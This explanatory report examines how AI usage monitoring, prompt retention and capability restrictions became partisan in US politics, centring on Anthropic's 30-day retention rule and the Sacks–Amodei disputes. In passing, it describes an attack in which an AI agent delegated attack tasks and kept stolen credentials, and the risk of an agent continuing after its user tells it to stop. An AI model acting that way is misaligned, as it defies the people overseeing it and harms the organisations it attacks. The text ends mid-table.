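# Privacy Violation or Responsible Governance: How AI Safety Measures Become Partisan in United States Politics

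## What is monitored, what is restricted, and what framing means

The companies that build general-purpose AI models monitor how people use them and restrict what the models will do. They present both practices as safety measures, meant to keep customers from using a model for fraud, hacking or making weapons. In United States politics, some people call these practices surveillance, censorship or gatekeeping, while others call them responsible governance. The dispute concerns many people outside the industry, since about half of American adults now report using AI chatbots, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AI Chatbots as Companions* (2026).

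A *frontier developer* is a company that builds the most capable of these models. The main American ones are OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), and Anthropic (Claude). Anthropic is a party to most of the recent disputes. Its own pages are good evidence of what it did and said, but much weaker evidence of whether it was right.

### Monitoring and restriction

*Usage monitoring* is automated or human checking of users' prompts and a model's answers for misuse. Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write an email that seems to come from a bank and asks for the reader's password. A *classifier*, a program that scores a prompt or answer for signs of a given kind of misuse, gives the request a high score for fraud. An employee may then look at the conversation.

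Internet companies did something similar long before chatbots. Google computes a digital fingerprint of every email attachment its users send or receive and compares it with the fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse, according to *Digital Dog Sniffers* (2025), an article in the *Columbia Law Review*. In 2023 the national clearinghouse for such material received more than 36 million reports, nearly all of them from technology companies. Fingerprints only match files that someone has already identified, while a classifier has to assess new sentences, which leaves more room for error. It can miss a disguised request or flag a crime novelist.

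The word "monitoring" also covers different practices. A program can score a prompt as it arrives without storing it, a company can store the prompt for a set period (*data retention*), or an employee can read it. People who accept automatic scoring may still object strongly to the storage or the reading.

*Capability restriction* means withholding a model, or blocking or weakening its help in certain fields or for certain users. A biology student might ask Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, how a virus enters a cell. If a classifier flags the question, a less capable model answers instead, which is called a *fallback*. *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, a briefing for corporate buyers from the consultancy Forrester, reports that the fallback covers cybersecurity, biology and chemistry and, by Anthropic's own figure, is used in under 5% of sessions.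 Whether users know about a restriction matters too. In *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Anthropic had been downgrading certain requests without telling users and changed course within days, after criticism.

Monitoring and restriction often occur together, because a system has to score a request before diverting it. But a company can restrict use without monitoring anyone, for example by refusing to release a model at all.

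### What a frame is

The idea of a *frame* comes from the study of communication. Entman (1993), in *Framing*, defined framing as selecting "some aspects of a perceived reality" and making them more salient, or easier to notice, understand and remember, to promote a particular view of an issue. Someone who frames an issue typically defines a problem, names a cause, makes a moral judgment and suggests a remedy, though a given text need not contain all four. Entman's example was American news coverage during the cold war. Reporters identified foreign civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as its source, condemned atheistic aggression, and commended American support for the other side.

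Wording of this kind can change opinion substantially. Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Of those asked, 72% chose the certain option. When the researchers described the same option as 400 certain deaths, only 22% chose it.

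Another of his examples, from survey research on AIDS, is closer to the present subject. A majority supported the rights of people with AIDS when the question stressed civil liberties, and a majority supported mandatory testing when it stressed public health.

Entman cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it changed anyone's mind, because readers bring their own beliefs to what they read. Someone with firm views on civil liberties might reject mandatory testing however a pollster words the question. A frame is also not necessarily false, since two people can describe the same measure accurately and still leave listeners with opposite impressions by choosing different facts.

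### One measure, described twice

To run safety checks, Anthropic began in June 2026 to require 30-day storage of prompts and answers for its most capable models, which it calls *Mythos-class* and which include Fable 5. The rule affected business customers with *zero data retention*, a contract term under which the developer does not keep their prompts and answers. Ordinary subscribers saw no change because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

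Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through, and checking each prompt alone can miss the pattern. In lebovic's thread *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos* on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a customer posting as pseudosavant objected to Anthropic's promise to delete the data after 30 days "in almost all cases". The user wrote that "almost" would let the company hold data for as long as it liked, and that for a programmer the data could amount to an entire codebase.

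Sorted into Entman's four parts, the two descriptions look like this:

| | Storing prompts as a privacy violation | Storing prompts as responsible governance |
|---|---|---|
| **Problem** | Confidential work sits in storage that customers had contracted to avoid | Attackers spread misuse over many requests, and single checks miss it |
| **Cause** | A developer that changes its terms and decides its own exceptions | Spies, extortionists and others who turn a powerful model to harmful ends |
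| **Moral judgment** | Customers who did nothing wrong lose their confidentiality | Whoever sells a dangerous capability has a duty to look for abuse |
| **Remedy** | Restore zero data retention, or leave the data with the customer | Store for a limited time, restrict and log staff access, then delete |

Much of each framing's persuasiveness comes from what it omits. People who call the new rule a privacy violation seldom mention that only a small set of approved Anthropic reviewers may read a conversation, and only if it is flagged for potential serious harm or the customer asks in writing. The rule also overrode the promise of no storage that some customers already had, which those who call it responsible governance seldom dwell on.

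Framing cannot settle how many serious attacks the stored data reveals that other checks would miss, or how often the exceptions to deletion apply. Anthropic explained its reasoning on both points when it announced the rule, but gave no numbers.

### Three questions to keep apart

Arguments about these measures often slide between three questions:

1. Who watches or restricts, a company or the government?
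2. Who bears the cost?
3. Who can check the one in charge?

The government can later obtain and use records that an AI company holds. *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes a case from September 2025, when federal investigators were looking for a child exploitation suspect they knew only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover agent about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from *Star Trek*. Prosecutors obtained a warrant that identified the suspect by that prompt and ordered OpenAI to hand over the matching user's name, account details and internet addresses. Restrictions can also come first from a company and then from the government. *Anthropic's AI safety paradox* (Stan, 2026) describes how Anthropic withheld its most powerful model from the public early in the year and later released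 it, before the White House shut down the company's flagship models in June.

The people burdened by a safeguard are rarely the ones who benefit from it. When a company stores prompts, the customer with trade secrets or patient records carries the risk of a leak. More than 300,000 conversations with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, leaked in 2025, and some contained names and passwords. A fallback gives an honest biologist or security engineer a worse answer. But dropping the safeguards may harm a hospital or business that never had a contract with the developer, if an extortionist attacks it with a model's help.

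A large business customer can check an AI company by negotiating, demanding audit records or taking its money elsewhere. Anthropic says it records every instance of staff access in a log that reviewers cannot alter, and it lets eligible organizations add their own encryption keys. An individual subscriber can do little except leave. People can check the government through courts, elections and Congress, although these work slowly and secrecy can weaken them. Control by a private company and control by the government are therefore each reassuring in one way and worrying in another, and a speaker who distrusts both may still have to say which is worse.

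### Party disputes and customer disputes

A dispute about AI can sound political without being partisan. In a *party dispute*, elected officials or candidates divide over a measure largely along party lines. In a *customer dispute*, a seller and its buyers disagree over terms and can settle the matter by contract.

The storage rule began as a customer dispute, which Anthropic could address without a vote in Congress. In *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company announced a system that keeps the stored data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and said it had worked on the design with more than 100 customers in fields such as finance, health care and law.

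The dispute over the SECURE Data Act, a Republican bill for a national privacy standard, is plainly partisan. At a House subcommittee hearing in June 2026, Republicans argued that businesses need a single national rule, while Democrats argued that Congress should not override stronger state protections (Quinlan, 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*). But party has been only one factor in federal privacy legislation. The main privacy bill of 2024 had a sponsor from each party, and some earlier attempts failed because lawmakers from California and other states defended their own states' laws.

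Who does the monitoring also affects who objects. On December 3, 2026, Representative April McClain Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, introduced a bill on the federal government's handling of personal data and accused the Trump administration of "blatant disregard" for Americans' privacy (Office of Congresswoman April McClain Delaney, *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections*, 2026). Here an opposition politician makes a privacy argument against the party in power rather than an AI company. One member's press release does not establish what a whole party thinks.

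Research on political language suggests looking more at how parties describe AI than at how often they mention it. *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), a study of speeches about AI and work in 33 parliaments, found that party families differed only modestly in how much attention they gave the subject but greatly in how they diagnosed it. Roughly nine in ten radical-left speeches with a clear diagnosis presented AI as a threat to work, while parties of the right mostly stressed opportunity. Because the study covers jobs rather than monitoring, it is useful here only as a guide to method. On American news coverage, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that right-leaning outlets reported a risk that the government would misuse AI to "push a leftist agenda" and so threaten free speech.

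### Why the law leaves so much to the companies

The United States has no comprehensive data privacy law, as the Congressional Research Service confirmed in August 2026. Federal statutes protect particular kinds of data, such as medical records held by health care providers, and particular groups, such as children. At least 19 states have general privacy laws. California's law limits how businesses collect, use, keep and share personal information. In the autumn of 2026, a director of the privacy association IAPP told Quinlan that the chance of Congress passing a comprehensive law before the end of the year was "vanishingly small".

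In much of the country, a company's own policy is the main rule. EPIC, which campaigns for stricter rules, says in *America Needs a Strong Privacy Law* that businesses may use data for any reason they disclose in privacy policies that few people read. This overstates businesses' freedom where state or sector laws apply, but it describes the federal default fairly well.

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches by the government, but not by private companies acting on their own initiative. In *The Fourth Amendment State Agency Requirement*, Gray (2024) questioned that rule and quoted Justice Samuel Alito's remark that some of the greatest threats to privacy today may come from powerful private companies.

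The Supreme Court's most recent major decision in this area, *Chatrie v. United States*, leaves the rule in place. On June 29, 2026, the Court held that police conduct a search when they demand a person's phone location records from a technology company (UNC School of Government, *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search*, 2026). The decision concerned police access to the records and did not forbid Google from collecting them.

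It is less certain how far the Fourth Amendment protects chatbot conversations from the police. EFF, a digital rights group, says the government already needs a warrant for them. In May 2026, however, the Congressional Research Service found no federal decision on whether users have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. An older doctrine holds that people lose that expectation in information they voluntarily give to a third party, and *Chatrie* weakened it only for location data. A legal analysis from Best Lawyers instead cites a 2010 appeals court ruling that required a warrant for the contents of emails held by a provider. EFF's position may well prevail, but courts have not yet established it.

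If the government directs a private company's search closely enough, courts treat the company as the government's agent, and the Fourth Amendment also applies. The Supreme Court reached that result for railroads that tested employees for drugs under federal regulations. Appeals courts have declined to extend it to internet companies that report child abuse images, because the law requires them to report what they find but not to search for it. A statute that ordered AI developers to search their users' prompts for evidence of crime would be much harder to defend on that ground.

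## How AI safety became a party matter

The Fourth Amendment treats a search a company makes on its own initiative differently from one the government directs. Republicans in Congress drew a similar line on AI when they accused the Biden administration of using grants and informal pressure to make private organizations censor on its behalf. Within two years, parts of the right had extended that accusation to "AI safety" in general, and then to one company.

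### From social media to AI

The censorship accusation was originally about social media. The Senate Commerce Committee argued in one report that the Biden administration had turned CISA, a federal cybersecurity agency that Congress created with broad bipartisan support, into "an unaccountable censorship agency". The committee warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" now had their sights on AI. It asked members to remember CISA when they considered new AI agencies, out of worry that an office set up to stop attacks might end up policing opinions.

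*Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, from the office of Congresswoman Harriet Hageman, a Wyoming Republican, describes two reports by her House subcommittee. In February 2024 the subcommittee objected to National Science Foundation grants, some worth millions of dollars, for AI tools that could censor online speech "at scale". In a follow-up report that December, it called AI "Censorship's Next Frontier". The February complaint was about public funding for research on online speech, which is very different from an AI company's own checks for hackers or bomb-makers.

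Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who chairs the House Judiciary Committee, extended the censorship charge to the AI industry on March 13, 2025, when he wrote to 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, and Anthropic. According to Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration*, he wanted five years of their communications with the Biden administration about limiting "harmful bias" and "algorithmic discrimination". Engadget called the letters subpoenas, but the committee's own list records them as requests for information.

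Those phrases can cover very different work. Limiting algorithmic discrimination can mean stopping a hiring tool from rejecting women or, on some views, adjusting a chatbot's answers about race. In his letters, Jordan sought evidence of government pressure on the companies, which he treated mainly as targets. The letters did not establish that any pressure had occurred. Jordan was already running a separate inquiry into foreign censorship of American speech, for which he had subpoenaed technology companies in February 2025. In March 2026 he reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and xAI, that the committee's subpoenas covered their communications with European officials, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026).

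Other Republicans took a less hostile approach to AI and worked with Democrats. On December 17, 2024, a House task force led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, published 89 recommendations on AI (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). The censorship report came out the same month.

### Vance's speech in Paris

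Vice President JD Vance gave the new administration's position at an international AI summit in Paris on February 11, 2025. He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", the title of a similar conference a couple of years earlier. He said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" (The Spectator, *JD Vance’s full speech on AI and the EU*).

The law firm Mintz, in *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), listed Vance's four priorities: keeping American AI the world's standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias, and helping workers. In a clip from Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*, Vance also accused hostile foreign governments of using AI to "surveil users and censor speech". He promised that American AI would not become a tool for "authoritarian censorship",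 according to TheWrap's *JD Vance Says AI Will Never Replace Humans*.

The speech thus associated "safety" with European regulation and excessive caution, and "free speech" with American industry. But Vance also said that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window" (quoted in Hodges, 2025, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*). He objected to a style of regulation and did not argue that companies should stop checking for misuse.

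### The "woke AI" order

On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on what he called "woke AI". He did so at an event hosted by the Hill & Valley Forum and *All-In*, a podcast by technology investors, as Axios (2025) reported. The text, published as the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), allows federal agencies to buy only large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that satisfy two principles:

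- **Truth-seeking.** A model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

Trump blamed "diversity, equity, and inclusion" for distorting AI and gave three examples. One model had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another had refused to celebrate white people's achievements but celebrated those of other groups. A third had told a user not to "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

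Agencies enforce the order through contracts. If a vendor breaks the principles and fails to fix the problem in a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model. A vendor can satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing information such as the standing instructions it gives the model. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and says the government should be "hesitant" to regulate how private-market models work.

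These rules are about slant in a model's answers and do not prohibit classifiers that look for hacking or biological weapons. But developers use much the same training methods to make a model less offensive and make it refuse dangerous requests, so a critic can easily treat both as one project of control.

Christopher Rufo, a conservative activist, praised the order as "incredible" in a post that appears in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*. Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, urged AI companies to fight it as "patently unconstitutional" in letters released by his office. He argued that the government should not use its purchasing power to press companies toward particular political views. He also cited the chatbot Grok's statement that "xAI tried to train me to appeal to the right". A chatbot's account of its own training is poor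 evidence, but Markey's main argument does not depend on it.

Jordan and Markey each accused a different president's White House of pressuring private companies to change their models' answers. Ryan Hauser of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, applied this complaint regardless of party. He told The American Bazaar that ideological neutrality in AI was "unworkable" and that laboratories would change their models' output to meet "the political requirements of the moment".

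### October 2025: Sacks, Clark, Hoffman and Amodei

In the autumn the dispute narrowed to Anthropic. The company's main critic was David Sacks, a venture capitalist and co-host of *All-In* who was then the White House's "AI and crypto czar". In December 2024, Trump had chosen him for that post and to lead the president's council of science advisers (McKenzie, 2024, *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’*). As czar he was a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days.

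The exchange began with a talk by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy. Clark described advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said AI companies should be open about what they build and listen to people's fears. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering." *Regulatory capture* occurs when a company shapes regulation to serve its own interests, for instance by burdening its rivals. Sacks also said Anthropic was "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups.

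The Decoder reported that Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration on many matters. He compared disclosure rules for AI to the labels on food and medicine, and said they could help avoid the kind of restrictive reaction that the nuclear industry faced.

*Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, described the "AI safety lobby" as a traditional ally of the left that was angry over lost influence. Krishnan accused an "AI safety industrial complex" of trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California.

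On October 20, Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys", along with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI. Hoffman, a LinkedIn co-founder and major Democratic donor, is a partner at Greylock, an investment firm that he said had invested in Anthropic. He added that some other labs disregarded safety and made bots that "sometimes go full-fascist", an apparent reference to xAI.

Sacks called Hoffman "the leading funder of lawfare and dirty tricks against President Trump", and Musk, who owns xAI, replied "Indeed." Hoffman responded that Sacks had evidently not read his post and offered a "professional conversation". Sacks then said the real issue was Anthropic's "agenda to backdoor Woke AI and other AI regulations through Blue states" such as California.

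404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* traces that remark to Anthropic's opposition to a ten-year ban on state AI regulation and its support for SB 53, a California law that makes the largest developers publish their safety protocols. Neither position dictates how a model answers questions about race or sex, so "woke" describes them poorly. But the word linked a disclosure law to a Democratic state and to the earlier complaint about slanted answers.

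Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied the next day. Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, stressed how much the company shared with the administration, including a $200 million agreement with the Pentagon and support for much of Trump's AI plan. He endorsed a recent remark by Vance that AI would probably both help and hurt people. He then answered the charges:

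- **On state laws:** Anthropic would prefer a federal standard but could not wait for Congress. The Senate had rejected the ten-year ban by 99 votes to 1, so almost every Republican senator had taken the same side as Anthropic.
- **On startups:** SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Tens of thousands of startups are also its customers.
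- **On bias:** A study by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, had found Anthropic's main model at the time less politically biased than most major competitors' models.

The last point is fairly strong evidence that Anthropic's models are not unusually "woke", because a conservative institution did the research. But Amodei chose which studies to cite, and he conceded that no model is balanced in every reply.

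Sacks denied targeting Anthropic. He noted that the White House had recently approved the company's Claude app for government use, and accused Anthropic of presenting itself "as a foe of the Trump administration". Amodei had once compared Trump to a "feudal warlord", so partisan feeling did not come only from the White House.

### August 2026: "a DMV for AI"

On March 26, 2026, Sacks said that his time as a special government employee had ended and that he would co-chair the science council, an advisory body, Reuters reported. In the next public exchange, in August, he spoke as a presidential adviser and investor and no longer as the czar.

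In *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, Kahn (2026) followed the argument from its start on *All-In*. A guest, the investor Gavin Baker, said he had heard from people he trusted that Amodei thought Anthropic "might be the only private company in the world at some point". Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". Sacks later pointed out that Amodei had not addressed the claim himself, but it remains hearsay.

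Amodei responded to the wider criticism on X. He wrote that the effect of regulation depends on what a rule requires. He thought Silicon Valley libertarians, who tend to see all regulation as regulatory capture, and people elsewhere, who see it as a limit on corporate power, both took too simple a view. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies, including itself, and give smaller competitors an advantage. He accepted that AI tends to concentrate economic power because powerful models need so much computing, and that AI companies had not yet delivered on their big promises.

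Sacks replied that a federal agency would become "a DMV for AI", comparing it to the state offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses. He said models would be held up for testing and approval while China, without the same constraints, moved ahead. According to Sacks, Amodei thought frontier AI was "too powerful to distribute", while Sacks and his allies thought it was "too powerful to centralize".

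Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, replied that most people accept driver's licenses and vehicle inspections, and that China already has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. China's rules weaken Sacks's comparison but do not refute it, because a labeling rule need not delay a model's release.

The dispute had also moved to rules that would require an agency's approval. Such an agency could well create a queue of companies waiting for decisions, whereas a law like SB 53 avoids this by requiring large developers to publish a document. An approval agency would also give political appointees a way to reward or punish companies. That risk has some basis, since PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November 2026 that staff at the Commerce Department's AI center were informally reporting to the White House.

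Sacks and Trump spoke more harshly about AI safety concerns in September, after warnings by Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, spread through Washington. Sacks suggested that Coxon's resignation was "orchestrated", according to Hallas (2026) in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players*. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks described public fear of AI as "becoming a panic". Trump, speaking by phone to an *All-In* conference, dismissed fears of catastrophe as a "hoax". Basu (2026) reported in *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* that people inside AI companies now feared any warning about catastrophic risk would sound like opposition to Trump.

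### Who stands where

Seven groups take part in these disputes, and several do not follow party lines. The table gives one representative of each, though one person cannot speak for a whole group. Some of the examples concern restrictions on chips or government purchasing rather than monitoring users.

| Group | Representative | Position | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tech right** | David Sacks, investor and Trump adviser | Opposed a federal agency to approve models (August 2026) | Delay would help China, and control of AI should stay dispersed |
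| **Populist right** | Wesley Hodges, conservative commentator | Criticized both Europe's emphasis on AI safety and Big Tech's handling of AI (February 2025) | Too much caution stifles innovation, and Big Tech does not share American values |
| **National-security Republicans** | Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas | Proposed that exported AI chips carry a way to verify their location (May 2025) | Advanced chips would strengthen the Chinese Communist Party |
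| **Democrats who favor regulation** | Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts | Urged companies to fight the "woke AI" order (2025) | Government contracts should not depend on political viewpoint |
| **Civil-liberties groups** | EFF | Holds that police need a warrant for chatbot conversations | Private conversations deserve constitutional protection wherever a company stores them |
| **Free-market analysts** | Ryan Hauser, Mercatus Center | Called ideological neutrality in AI "unworkable" (July 2025) | Companies will adjust their models to please whoever is in power |
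| **AI safety advocates** | Stuart Russell, computer scientist at UC Berkeley | Often jokes that a San Francisco sandwich shop faces more regulation than OpenAI (quoted in August 2026) | A powerful technology needs at least the oversight that ordinary businesses accept |

Republicans disagree substantially among themselves. Sacks wants few rules for American developers. In September 2025, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, a leading populist, and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit advanced models for federal risk evaluation before release. Cotton's proposal is a form of monitoring, although it would track hardware rather than conversations. Amodei cited Cotton and Hawley as allies on keeping American chips out of Chinese data centers.

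Anthropic's standing with Republicans also varied with the subject. Six weeks after the October exchange, the company's head of national security testified before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican. His written statement, Chhabra (2025), *Countering China’s Challenge to American AI Leadership*, presented Anthropic as contributing to American strength. These senators were willing to hear from a company that the White House's AI czar had just accused of fear-mongering, although an invitation to testify is not an endorsement.

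In May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the White House enough that officials considered reviewing the most capable models before release. The plan would have allowed 90 days for review, but Trump weakened it after Sacks and industry leaders objected. The disagreement was partly between officials who had different worries about the same model.

Democrats are divided as well. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, in 2024 after Nancy Pelosi and other California Democrats in Congress opposed it. In September 2025 he signed SB 53, a less strict bill. Hoffman defended the leading AI companies as responsible, but he had money invested in one of them, so Democrats who want tighter rules for those companies have little reason to accept his defense.

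Free-market analysts agree with only part of the Republican position. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's Paris speech for rejecting "speech-limiting" European regulation. Five months later, Hauser objected to Trump's own attempt to influence AI models' output. Both positions reflect a dislike of government control over speech.

Civil-liberties groups also don't align neatly with either party. EFF is mainly concerned with police access to chatbot records, while EPIC wants strict limits on what companies collect, so a company could satisfy one group and still anger the other.

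### The regulatory-capture argument

Sacks's charge against Anthropic combines three premises:

1. Anthropic gains from the rules it supports.
2. Its rivals lose more from those rules than it does.
3. Its safety reasons are a pretext.

The first two concern effects, which outsiders can try to measure, while the third concerns motive. Even if all three are true, the rules could still be worth having, just as a strict fire code may save lives even though sprinkler manufacturers profit from it.

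Evidence that Anthropic gains from a new law would include customers who chose it because of the law, or proof that complying cost it almost nothing. The second is plausible for SB 53. Anthropic had already proposed its own transparency framework as a model for federal legislation, so a disclosure law probably required little that it was unwilling to do. Before SB 53 took effect, however, Anthropic's annualized revenue grew from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months, according to Amodei. The company could therefore prosper without the law, though it could still benefit from it.

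**Do rivals lose more?** A good test would compare compliance costs as a share of each company's revenue and count the startups that delayed or abandoned products because of a rule. SB 53 exempts startups, so it gives little support to the claim that they lose more. Its burden on large rivals also appears light. OpenAI's head of global affairs said the company was "pleased" with the law, and Meta called it a step in the right direction, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. Neither company treated the law as a serious threat, though companies have reasons to be polite about a law that a governor has just signed.

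Gizmodo also found little evidence that Anthropic was mainly responsible for state regulation. Anthropic spent $910,000 on lobbying in the second quarter of 2025, nearly three times what it spent the quarter before, but OpenAI had spent more in 2024 than Anthropic had so far in 2025.

The premise is much stronger against an approval agency, because lawyers, testing and months of delay burden a small company more than a large one. Kahn, who favors regulation, acknowledged that big restaurant chains probably cope with rules more easily than family shops do. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose a further difficulty because their makers cannot easily recall them or monitor their use. Amodei says he wants rules that leave room for such models, so a test of his reply would be whether Anthropic supports exemptions that actually protect them.

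According to *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (Bolt, 2026), Sacks pointed out in September 2026 that AI companies do not need Washington's permission to slow down. On this view, Anthropic could build more slowly if it believed its own warnings. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to less careful competitors, so a sincere company would also want a rule that binds everyone. A company's refusal to slow down alone is therefore weak evidence that its warnings are a pretext.

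Costly choices that no law requires are more informative. Anthropic held back its most powerful model early in 2026, and Amodei says the company gave up significant revenue by refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control. Both choices suggest that its safety concerns are not purely a pretext, but withholding a model also draws attention to how powerful it is, and a hard line on China pleases national-security Republicans. Internal documents showing that executives doubted the dangers they described in public would be far stronger evidence for Sacks, but he produced none in either exchange.

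Anthropic's critics have interests of their own. 404 Media accepted that warnings about dangerous AI can make AI companies look more valuable, but considered Sacks and Musk poor messengers, since both had gained influence over policy by working for the president. In July 2025 Sacks's firm, Craft Ventures, led a $22 million investment in Vultron, which makes AI tools for federal contractors. Vultron's announcement mentioned Sacks's White House role. Sacks and the firm say they have sold large parts of their AI holdings.

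His argument about Anthropic may still be right, but the same test applies to companies and investors who oppose regulation, because blocking a rule can be as profitable as writing one. By autumn 2025, Silicon Valley firms had put more than $100 million into new political groups to promote AI before the 2026 midterm elections.

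## Usage monitoring and the fight over keeping prompts for 30 days

Sacks and Anthropic argued mainly about laws and agencies, but the 30-day storage rule of June 2026 required no law or agency action. Anthropic imposed it on its own customers, many of whom objected, and within three months the company had announced a different design.

### From a prompt to a closed account

Monitoring of a frontier model usually runs in five steps:

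1. The developer or its cloud partner stores the prompt and the answer.
2. Classifiers score them. Some work as the request arrives, when they can still block it or divert it to a weaker model. Others work later, on stored text.
3. A score above a set threshold produces a flag.
4. An approved reviewer may open the flagged conversation and judge whether the classifier was right.
5. The company acts on misuse, for instance by closing the account or, in rare cases, going to the police.

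The company chooses the threshold, and a lower one catches more attackers but also flags more innocent people. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article in the AI newsletter *The Batch*, points out that neither developer has disclosed the specific criteria it uses to judge something a cyberattack or "unsafe". A security firm whose employees study malicious software therefore can't tell in advance which of their conversations someone outside the firm may read.

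The last step can affect a customer who has done nothing wrong. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out other companies' models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon may email an account holder to ask about a possible violation. It may suspend access to a model, or to all of Bedrock, if the customer has broken the terms or does not answer. A company that overlooks the email could lose a service its own products depend on.

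Anthropic has also reworded its promises about review since June. The June version allowed review only after a flag for potential serious harm or a customer's written request, and stated that reviewers' software prevented copying and export. The current version, *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, states that review takes place through "a controlled access path", gives a flag for "potential harm" only as an example of what can lead to review, and omits the sentence about copying.

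The exception to deletion also changed, from data that was part of a safety investigation in June to data that the automated systems have flagged now. Both versions also let Anthropic keep data when the law requires it. According to *The Batch*'s comparison, Anthropic's general policy allows it to keep flagged content for up to two years. Each edit loosens the written commitment, though Anthropic may not have changed what it does.

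### Why one request may not be enough

A classifier that sees only one request has very little information to judge it by. For example, most questions about how a company's login system works come from people who maintain login systems.

Evidence that a customer is an attacker can build up over repeated requests. As a made-up example, suppose one customer in 100,000 is an attacker, and attackers are ten times as likely as other customers to make a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the sender is an attacker is about 1 in 10,000, which is far too low to justify closing an account. If each further request is equally strong evidence, the chance rises to about 1 in 1,000 after two requests and about 1 in 2 after five.

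Real requests are not independent in this way. A penetration tester, whom companies pay to break into their own systems, may make dozens of similar requests for good reasons. But a program that scores each request without keeping it has to start from 1 in 100,000 every time.

A company could keep only the scores and discard the text. But it would not be able to recheck old conversations after learning of a new kind of attack, and reviewers would have no text to check when deciding whether a flag was a mistake.

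Anthropic and OpenAI give examples of what single checks can miss. In its September announcement, Anthropic said that some attempted misuse involved passwords or keys stolen from business customers. The thief then looks like a paying client, and only a change in the account's behavior reveals the theft. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report. An operation against roughly 50 organizations used an AI agent that delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds a risk that involves no criminal, in which an agent keeps working after its user has told it to stop.

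Anthropic has an interest in defending its own rule, so OpenAI's agreement is better evidence than Anthropic's word alone. OpenAI was advertising that it did not store customers' prompts, and it would have gained from saying that checking each request on its own was enough, but it conceded that it was not. Neither company has shown, however, that 30 days is the right period, or how many attacks it would have missed if it had kept prompts for only seven days.

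### Ten million conversations

Because serious misuse is rare, even a very accurate classifier will flag mostly innocent people. In a hypothetical case where 100 of 10 million conversations are malicious, a classifier that catches 99% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 malicious conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
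| **Malicious** | 99 | 1 | 100 |
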